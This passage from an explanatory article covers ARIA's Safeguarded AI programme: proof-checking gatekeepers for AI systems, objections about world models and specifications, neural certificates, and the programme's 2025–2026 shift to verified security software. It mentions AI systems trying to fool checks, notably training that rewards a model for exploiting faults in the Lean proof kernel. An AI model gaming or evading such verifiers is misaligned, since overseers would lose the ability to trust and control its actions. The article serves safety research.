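With half-hourly decisions and an ε of one in 10,000, this gives 99.5 per cent for a day but only 17 per cent for a year. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the model, not from the proof. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can allow for any action within a stated range, much as the driving rules allow for the car in front braking at any rate up to a limit. A wider range makes the model more likely to be right but leads to more refusals.

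Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. They acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Such attacks resemble Lampson's problem of channels that nobody had listed. They propose to address them by extending the proofs down to processors, memory and sensors.

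They add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can read and challenge an explicit assumption, such as the 10 MW of wind, though it may still be false.

A second group of objections concerns the specification. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it while causing the harm they wanted to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult and suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when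 they cannot specify each part. For example, they can require that a car does not hit anyone without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph.

Narrow specifications are practical, but they protect only against hazards that someone has named. The DNA synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that is not on its list. A conservative specification that permitted only sequences known to be harmless would prevent this, but would also block much useful research.

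Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by producing cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. The obstacle at 8 m is such a case, and the engineer would see at once from it that natural numbers were the wrong choice. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revision of ARIA's plan from May 2026, Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as machines take over the search for proofs. The programme is funding work on tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions.

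The remaining technical objection is that proofs may not scale. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes a lot of specialised labour, and they expect AI systems to do most of it. The mathematical results of 2026 support that expectation. For example, Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

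A proof about a learned controller may be much harder, because it must account for the network's many weights as well as the machine's motion. Ammann accepts that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. She favours *neural certificates*, learned functions that establish a property if they pass a simpler check. One kind is trained to assign a number to each state of the system, and the checker only has to verify that this number falls at every step until the system reaches its target. Black-Box Simplex reduces the work in another way, by verifying each plan over a limited time instead of verifying the network for every possible input. Where no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a weaker guarantee, an estimated limit on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

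### What ARIA changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan included £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper would need, but ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

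Dalrymple also argued that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to fool than tests are, because a proof must cover every case. The Lean bugs found the following summer qualify this argument, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards a model for finding a fault in the kernel.

ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems such as power grids and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI models openly available, but concluded that this was wrong. A gatekeeper restrains only AI systems whose actions pass through it, so it offers no protection against someone who runs a powerful model without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely.

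The programme therefore now aims mainly to strengthen the systems that an AI model might attack. It still relies on a small checker and an untrusted prover, but the proofs are about software such as a firewall. There is better evidence for this use. In an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That result supports verified software but does not show that anyone can verify an AI system's decisions about a power grid.

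The work so far is mostly preparatory. ARIA lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a single definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. ARIA does not report any gatekeeper running a supply chain or a grid.

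In September 2026, ARIA opened a call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions about attackers. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. These attacks can test the assumptions behind the proofs. If an attack succeeds even though every proof is valid, the team will have to look for the fault in its specification, its assumptions or the hardware.
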